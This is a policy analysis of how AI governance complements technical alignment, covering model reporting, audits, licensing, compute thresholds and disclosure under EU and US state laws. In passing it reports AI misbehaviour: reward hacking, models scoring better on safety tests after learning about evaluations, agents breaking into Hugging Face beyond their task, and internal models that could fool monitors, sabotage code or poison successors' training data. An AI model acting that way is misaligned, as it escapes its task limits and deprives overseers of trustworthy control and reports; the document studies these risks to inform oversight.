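# Governance as a complement to technical alignment: model reporting, audits, licensing and international coordination

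## What governance adds to technical alignment

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for the organisations that build, release and use artificial intelligence. Technical alignment is research and engineering aimed at making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its designers intend. Alignment researchers work on the system itself, through its training, its feedback or the tools for inspecting it. Governance works through extrinsic mechanisms, which are rules, institutions and incentives outside the system that shape how people build and use it. Examples include a law that requires a company to publish its safety tests, a treaty, and an insurer's refusal to cover a risky product.

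Alignment is hard partly because developers, the organisations that train models, can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a measurable stand-in for it. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes two common failures. In reward hacking, the system learns to score well on the stand-in without doing what the developer wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a different goal that happened to fit the training data, which can happen even when the reward is perfect. For example, an agent that had learned to fetch a coin at the end of a video-game level often still ran to the end after researchers moved the coin. The survey counts governance as one of four areas of alignment work, but using "alignment" only for the technical part makes it easier to see what technical work and governance can each do without the other.

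### Why alignment research is not enough

If researchers discovered how to make models far safer, the discovery alone would not oblige companies to use it. Ji and colleagues cite a poll in which 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that leading AI laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and submit to outside audits. Practice has lagged behind this agreement. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given risk level. That was more than double the number a year earlier, but they also found that companies were inconsistent in using new tools for marking and tracing AI-made content.

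Safety work also takes developers time and loses them sales. Customers value a model that writes good code, as Bengio and colleagues note, but the same skill can be used to attack computer systems. A company that delays a release for three months bears the whole cost and loses some customers to rivals, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, models AI development as a game in which, under certain assumptions about payoffs, each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone showed restraint.

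Outsiders also cannot easily check a developer's claims about alignment, because the developer holds the model, the training data and the test results. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that only a few private, self-interested actors know the risks, and that legislators depend on them for expertise. This hurts careful developers too, because outsiders would struggle to tell their claims from a careless competitor's, and buyers will not pay extra for alignment they cannot verify.

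Even a perfectly obedient AI system can harm people other than its owner. Ji and colleagues therefore place misuse and negligence outside misalignment. They mention researchers who inverted their own drug-discovery model to search for poisons; the model did as asked and produced 40,000 toxic molecules. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a less obvious case, in which a small hacking group meets a target that runs unfamiliar software, and a model explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each answer is permissible by itself, but together they put the target within reach. This requires no alignment failure, unlike the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face although they had recognised that the attack fell outside their task.

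Großmann also argues that good behaviour in single systems need not add up to good behaviour in groups of them. In one experiment Großmann reports, researchers built organisations of AI agents from models trained on a written set of ethical principles. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on the principles. Großmann concedes that nobody had established that the individual agents were aligned to begin with, so the experiment supports only the conclusion that safety training does not automatically carry over from one agent to many. Scale matters for single systems too, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

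Training methods take their target as given, so someone must also decide what the system should be aligned with. Großmann takes a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel (instructions, intentions, preferences, interests, values), and these often conflict. A gambler who asks for the nearest casino is expressing a preference that may harm their interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes the problem to who specifies the objectives and who bears the risk when they fail, and concludes that governance is the "primary medium" of alignment. That overstates the role of governance, since engineers would still need a way to make a model hold the chosen values. Gabriel and a co-author have proposed a fair process for choosing the principles. Großmann rightly answers that this only moves the difficulty to defining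 a fair process, but legislatures and courts, unlike a company's training team, are at least attempts at one.

There are arguments for relying on alignment alone. Großmann considers the objection that alignment research is meant to prevent catastrophe, not every harm AI causes. The reply that nobody can identify all catastrophic risks in advance is fair but does not fully answer the objection. If the main danger is a system that escapes human control, penalties cannot remove it, because a model, unlike a company, is not deterred by fines. A well-aligned model would also remain safe in countries that have no AI law. That advantage is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo the effects of techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from such models.

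### What rules cannot demand

A law requiring every model to be aligned can work only if engineers can build such a model and inspectors can recognise one. Großmann collects mathematical results on recognition. For feed-forward networks, a basic kind of neural network, deciding whether a given alignment property holds on every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all large cases. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, which means that no procedure answers it correctly every time. Where the range of inputs has no limit, a finite number of tests cannot in general settle whether the property holds.

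These are worst-case results. They rule out a universal certificate of alignment, but an inspector can still gather good evidence about one model in one use, which is roughly what regulators of aircraft and medicines work with. Good evidence about AI models is scarce, however. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards, still succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. If a law that year had required models to resist such attacks, it would have banned leading products or, more likely, been interpreted more weakly than it was written. Test scores can also mislead. Großmann cites an experiment in which models that had trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with being tested.

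AI rules depend on technical work for their content. Alignment researchers produce the tests, monitors and safeguards that lawmakers can specify in a statute. If lawmakers act before these exist, they have no concrete measures to require.

### Four mechanisms

In model reporting, a developer discloses a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards to the public or a regulator. Developers can do this through safety frameworks or through system cards, which are documents published with a model. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay that first circulated in 2023, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues divide reporting into disclosure, which goes to the public, and registration, which goes to the government and may come with a ban on unregistered models. Disclosure alone doesn't prohibit anything, so it helps only if customers, journalists or officials can act on what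 they read.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices meet a standard. The auditor may examine how the company governs itself, a model before release, or the products that other firms build on the model. Ji and colleagues give METR as an early example, which worked with OpenAI to test GPT-4 and with Anthropic to test Claude 2. These arrangements were voluntary, so a developer could decline them.

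Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, without prior permission. Under reporting or auditing alone, a developer can sell a model while officials are still reading about it, but under a licensing rule the developer must wait for approval. For this to work, officials must know what to approve. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 medical devices containing AI by October 2022, but a device that reads scans has a stated use. By contrast, Guha and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full range of uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it.

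International coordination is agreement among states, or among companies in different states, on what they will build, test or share. It matters because a model can affect people beyond the borders of the country whose rules govern it. Ji and colleagues list older bodies that might serve as templates: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assembles scientific assessments, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and checks whether members follow them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear activity. Rivals who sign an agreement also need a way to check that the others are keeping it, which is called treaty verification.

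The mechanisms depend on one another. An auditor needs claims to check, and these come from the developer's report, so a clean audit confirms little if the report commits the developer to little. A licensing office that cannot test models itself needs audits as evidence. An agreement between states needs reports so that each side knows what the other's developers are doing, audits so that it can trust those reports, and a power like licensing so that each government can stop developers in its own country. In practice the categories also overlap. Guha and colleagues observe that a register becomes public disclosure once the agency publishes its contents, and that an audit becomes a licence if officials must review it before a model is released. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses a hybrid in which governments license private regulators, who do the auditing.

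Current law relies mostly on reporting. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to risk and includes rules for developers of general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice of 2025 gives those developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires disclosure and incident reports from developers of frontier models. The statute defines these models by a fixed threshold of training computation, although the term usually means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, is very similar to SB 53 in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent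 third party, starting on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call the audit requirement a significant further step. None of the three state laws requires developers to get a permit before releasing a model.

### How regulation can miss its own goals

Guha and colleagues apply the idea of alignment to regulation itself. They assess whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. A rule is technically feasible if there are methods, agreed among engineers, for doing what it requires. A rule can fail this test because no method exists (in 2023 they doubted that anyone could reliably watermark AI-written text), because experts interpret a word like "fairness" in incompatible ways, or because the available methods serve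 one aim at the expense of another. A rule is institutionally feasible if the government has the capacity to develop it and carry it out. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022, so most proposals start at a disadvantage on institutional feasibility.

They sort the four proposals roughly as follows:

| | Informs the public | Government review or approval | Applies before release |
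|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | No | Limited | Yes |
| Licensing | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | No | Yes | No |

Even a workable rule can fail because its objective, or the behaviour it produces, does not reduce the harm that prompted it. Guha and colleagues call this regulatory mismatch. For example, US hiring guidance treats it as a warning sign when a protected group's selection rate falls below 80% of the majority's. Companies have built that threshold into hiring software, commonly by discarding data that correlates with group membership. That data may include the best predictor of job performance, in which case the software becomes less accurate and is not obviously fairer. Guha and colleagues also describe value conflict, where two legitimate goals obstruct each other. Federal agencies had orders to look for racial disparities in their programmes,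 but privacy law required them to collect as little personal data as possible, and 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered this work.

Their leading example is biological weapons. They argued in 2023 that restricting large language models might do little against bioterrorism, because Wikipedia offered pointers much like a chatbot's, and because the restriction would have missed the drug-discovery model that produced the 40,000 toxic molecules, which was smaller and of another type. The point about specialised models still holds, but the comparison with Wikipedia looks weaker now. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with making biological weapons. This does not demonstrate that the models can provide such help, but a restriction that suited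 the models of 2023 poorly may suit later ones better, so anyone using the frame has to reapply it as capabilities change.

For the United States, Guha and colleagues recommend starting with measures that inform the government. They favour adverse event reports and third-party audits, supervised by a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They advise against a single AI regulator because at least eight federal agencies already have authority over AI in their own fields. They also suspect that licensing would protect the large firms that can afford it. SB 53 similarly tries to generate evidence for later decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the dilemma behind this approach, which is that regulating too early may entrench bad policy but waiting too long leaves people exposed. *Regulating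 the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that advances too quickly for prescriptive rules.

Learning from early harms before intervening is sensible when those harms are small, but much less so when the harm could be on the scale of a pandemic, because the lessons would come too late to prevent it. Guha and colleagues discuss a case for licensing made by OpenAI researchers, who want the state to intervene earlier, at the training stage, because someone can steal or leak a model its developer never meant to release.

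## Which developers and models the rules cover

Intervening during training requires a trigger that works before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Most current laws on frontier models use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as a multiplication. Legal duties begin above a set amount, called a compute threshold. Duties can also depend on a company's revenue, a model's capabilities in tests, its number of users, or an official's decision to designate it.

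### The triggers in current law

The EU AI Act places light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text with amendments to July 2026, puts a model in the second group if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged by suitable tests and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act treats compute as evidence of capability, so a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

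Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria the Commission must weigh when it designates a model, starting with the model's size, training data and compute. The criteria also include the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption concerns only one criterion, so a widely used model is not classed as having systemic risk on that basis unless the Commission designates it.

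American states set their thresholds by compute and revenue. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A developer that has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each model it releases. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

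The revenue threshold was a concession to industry. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) first set it at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. In two further concessions recorded by the committee, the bill stopped covering models below the compute threshold, and the Attorney General lost the power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Revenue indicates fairly well who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of who is building something dangerous. For example, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing would owe California only the basic report.

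The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, and it identified large developers by their spending on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced that spending test with a revenue test. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two thresholds as California's law and exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research. Illinois's SB 315 has the same thresholds and takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

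Under a federal discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a company with $50 million or less in yearly revenue would not be a frontier developer, however large its model.

| Rule | Training compute | Company revenue | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable) | None | Tested capability; designation, which can take account of users |
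| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | None |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | None |
| Federal draft | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million to be covered; over $500 million to count as large | None |

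### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate, which appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the model first computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more.

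A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of California's, so the model triggers the EU's heavier duties but none under SB 53. A model of the same size would cross California's threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens. The Commission allows an error margin of 30% of the reported estimate, which here gives a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

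Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples assumes that the Nvidia H100 chips used to train a model have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and run at 50% utilisation. At those rates, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Proposals to verify treaties by counting chips use the same calculation.

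Compute is useful as a trigger mainly because developers know early how much they will use. They have to reserve chips before a large training run, so they can tell by then whether the model will pass the threshold. The AI Act gives them two weeks from that point to notify the European Commission. The Commission also values compute as a single number that combines model size and data and that companies can calculate themselves. But it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability and describes the threshold only as the most suitable approach at present.

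### Where compute misleads

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If they halved the compute needed every year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train would have an equally capable successor at 10^25 two years later, which would no longer exceed the EU threshold. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number needed, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. A fixed threshold can therefore become too loose and too strict at the same time. To address both problems, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve.

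Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is harder to address by changing the compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. It must count the compute used to generate training data that is not public, including any data it discards, but generating text takes much less compute than training. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2% of its own training compute. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on those tokens would add 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about a tenth of the EU threshold, though the student may have gained much of the parent's ability.

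The first version of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. Neither the amended law nor California's has such a clause.

The laws don't count computation done when a model is used. The AI Act's total covers computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment", and the state laws count computing power used for training. Yet a model can often solve harder problems if it writes out thousands of words of intermediate reasoning, or tries a task many times and keeps the best attempt. A customer who uses a hundred times more computation on each answer may therefore get a much more capable system with the same legal status. The laws do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, so they exclude only part of the computation behind this gain.

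Other companies can also change a model after its release. In the European Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission concedes that few modifications come close to this threshold today, but a modification can be dangerous with far less compute. In the cases Bengio and colleagues reported, 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would be more than enough to bring back dangerous knowledge. Training the model on that many would take only about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, some fifty million times less than the Commission's threshold.

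Making the fraction fifty million times smaller would be a mistake, because every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model would then have the duties of a laboratory. The amount of compute used does not show whether a change is harmless or removes safeguards, so placing duties on the original developer is probably more practical. The American texts are less clear on this point. They count the original training run together with later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so it is arguable whether a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model must count the original run as its own.

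### Internal and open-weight models

Companies often use a model themselves before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include models used internally if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could argue that neither condition applies.

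State law covers this case better, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. Large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same duty. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the developer has to publish its report on a model only when it makes the model available to someone else, so people outside government may not learn that a powerful internal model exists.

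Publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, counts as making the model available. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no exemption for open-weight models. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. The Commission also excludes models from this exemption if their licences forbid commercial use or require separate permission once a product has more than a certain number of users.

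As the laws are written, a developer's location makes little difference to whether they apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and the AI Act also covers foreign companies that supply the EU market.

### How many models the lines catch

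Crowell & Moring say "only a handful" of models exceed 10^26 in 2026 and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also says that the threshold is several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs and that no model exceeds it. That cannot be right for 2026, because California's threshold is only one order of magnitude above an EU threshold that many models have crossed or are about to cross.

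Counts of models above the EU threshold are rougher. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of more than 30, attributed to the research group Epoch AI, but Tech Jack Solutions rates its own sourcing as weak. The figure fits reasonably well with *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), in which Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

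Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, calls the threshold outdated because it dates from 2023. According to the same article, France and Germany have pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already offers this in some form. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the July text kept the threshold at 10^25.

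Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it still wouldn't cover small, efficient or distilled ones and might exempt more of them. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Ziosi counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's system for years.

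### Using capability as the trigger

A capability trigger avoids many of these problems because it depends on what a model can do, however it was trained. It also excludes models that are large but narrow. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, which exceeds the lower compute threshold for general-purpose models (10^23 FLOP) but is not general-purpose.

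Capability triggers make coverage less certain and slower to determine. Nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so a capability trigger cannot by itself support duties that start with training, such as protecting the model from theft. Tests also show only the skills that testers can draw out, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason not to try hard. Independent testing also needs staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

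The EU also defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the class as others improve, even if it is as dangerous as before. A relative standard makes sense if the aim is to track the most advanced models, but much less if the concern is a skill that stays dangerous however good other models become, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

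Combining the two triggers seems better than choosing between them. Regulators can use compute to identify early which developers need attention, then use tests to decide how much. Under the AI Act, a developer above the compute threshold can submit benchmark results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but it carries the burden of proof and owes the heavier duties while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not count in its favor, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to manage. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to select the company, which must then define capability thresholds in its own safety framework. This is quicker to set up but lets each company choose the levels at which it must act. Neither approach automatically covers a dangerous model trained with little compute, though in Europe the Commission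 could designate one for the heavier duties if it learned of the model in time.

SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers can readily apply a compute threshold before training, but outsiders can verify it only moderately well, since they need the developer to disclose the model's size and data, or must estimate them. A published capability test would let outsiders repeat the measurement on any model they could use. If the test is classified, like the benchmark in the US government's 2026 review of models before release, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, developers cannot tell in advance whether a model will be covered, and the public cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

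## Model reporting: what developers must disclose

Developers above the thresholds must give the public and the state a set of documents, most of which began as voluntary disclosures. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and co-authors proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses and performance. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests. This gap mattered less when most models did one narrow job, such as recognising faces.

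Longer system cards followed, covering the filters and monitors around a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. A developer writes its safety framework before it knows what its next model can do. Companies publish these frameworks under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026). Readers need both documents because the framework contains the developer's commitments and the system card describes what the developer did about them for a particular model.

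American state laws now require both from large developers. Under these laws, the document published with each model is called a transparency report, and a system card counts as one if it contains the required information.

### What a reader can check in a system card

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's card for GPT-5. These sections covered sycophancy and deception, biological risk, cybersecurity, attacks by outside testers, and system-level protections. Readers can check considerably more of what is reported on some of these topics than on others.

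Results on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, are the easiest to check. Anyone with an account can put similar questions to the model and see whether the answers roughly match the reported results. Repeating the test exactly would require the developer's prompts, its grading rules and the same version of the model, which the developer may since have replaced. Deception is harder to check because testers often compare a model's answer with its intermediate reasoning, and companies usually show users only a summary of that reasoning.

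Readers depend almost entirely on the developer for information about a model's biological risk. Testers want to know what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards, so they often test a version without them, which the public cannot use. Developers also have good reason to keep the most dangerous test questions private. Readers can still check whether the reported score is below the threshold in the company's framework, if the report and the framework both give numbers.

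Outsiders can rerun cybersecurity tests built on public hacking exercises, but not those built on private networks. A model's score on these tests depends on the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation the testers allowed. If the developer doesn't report those details, readers should treat the score as a minimum, since a determined attacker may get more out of the model.

Readers can ask the outside testers named in a model card whether they did the work. The names alone don't show how long the testers had, which version they tested or whether the company could edit their findings. Any user can try to break system-level protections such as filters. One successful attack disproves a claim that a filter always works, but no number of failed attacks can prove it.

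Some missing details are small and easy to add, such as the number of attempts in a test. Without that number, readers can't work out how high the true failure rate might be. Suppose a model card reports no harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests. If the testers made 300 independent attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers. If the testers made only 30 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

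A model may also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly scoring of developers' openness, found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts developers' published safety claims into types, including claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that it is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, and that it was tested enough to justify release. With better data, outsiders could reproduce the measurements behind the first two types. The last is a judgement, and the most a developer can do is explain its reasoning so that others can dispute it.

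### What the rules require

The three state laws use nearly the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the basic transparency report to give only the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took under its framework. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The reports therefore need not mention most everyday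 harms, such as bad medical advice.

New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it, a difference that could matter. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify.

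The EU's voluntary Code of Practice uses two documents. The first is a model documentation form, which covers details such as the model's design, training data and energy use. Developers keep it up to date for companies that build on the model, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The second is a safety and security report, which developers of models with systemic risk also send to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire, run by the OECD, about an organisation's general practices. Readers can use the answers to compare companies but learn little about any one model.

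| Rule | Who receives what | When | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Public: framework, transparency report. State emergency office: summaries on internal use | Report by the day of release; summaries every three months by default | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California, with summaries and an ownership statement going to the new office | As in California, from 2027 | As in California |
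| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California, with an ownership statement and a redacted audit report | Transparency reports from 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California |
| EU Code | AI Office: safety framework, safety report, documentation form. Companies building on the model: parts of the form | Safety report before market release; form on request | Very little from the AI Office; sensitive details from any public summary |
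| Hiroshima framework | Public, through the OECD | Yearly updates | Anything, since answers are voluntary |

The American states and the EU have made nearly opposite choices about secrecy. In the states, the public gets an edited document and no agency automatically receives the original. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. In the EU, officials get a nearly complete document, and the developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The European arrangement is better for checking dangerous details, such as how well a safeguard resists attack, but it depends heavily on the competence of one office. The American reports reach more readers but give them less information.

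### Reporting on internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in internal use that is misaligned or has been compromised by an attacker could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into the company's code, or poison the training data of its successor.

The state laws do not specify what a developer's summaries of risk from internal use must contain. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators removed the underlying assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements. The EU Code is a little more specific, requiring the safety report to describe how the developer has used and expects to use the model, including to develop other models. But as Charnock and colleagues note, the Code doesn't specify which facts to report either.

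They propose questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. Do models usually work without human steering for seconds, hours or days? What share of changes to the training software does a human expert review? Has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it? What share of the computation for running models goes to internal ones? They would ask these questions about any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can also use it. That seems right, because releasing a model publicly does not make its access to the company's training systems any safer.

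A company could object that the answers would reveal its research strategy. Learning that a rival had moved much of its computing power to automated research might also push other companies to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Companies already volunteer some of this information, but the examples tend to make them look good. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases, and Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model had become four times as productive on average. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices alarming, but that risk is not a good reason to exempt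 companies from disclosure.

### How good the reports are

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect.

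Part of the fall in scores since 2024 comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score remained high. Outsiders need the compute figure to tell whether a compute threshold applies.

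The Index measures breadth, so a company can gain points for disclosing its energy use while saying little about weapons. *AI Transparency Atlas* is more informative about safety. In its sample of 100 model cards, over 90% included technical categories, but often less than half included safety-critical ones. But these figures measure only whether a card covers a subject, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that report safety tests often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

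Another weakness of frameworks is that developers can rewrite them. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and checked whether each company's own account of the revision disclosed what had changed. Where companies published such an account, they clearly identified about 36% of material changes, identified 34% only vaguely, and omitted 30%. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label.

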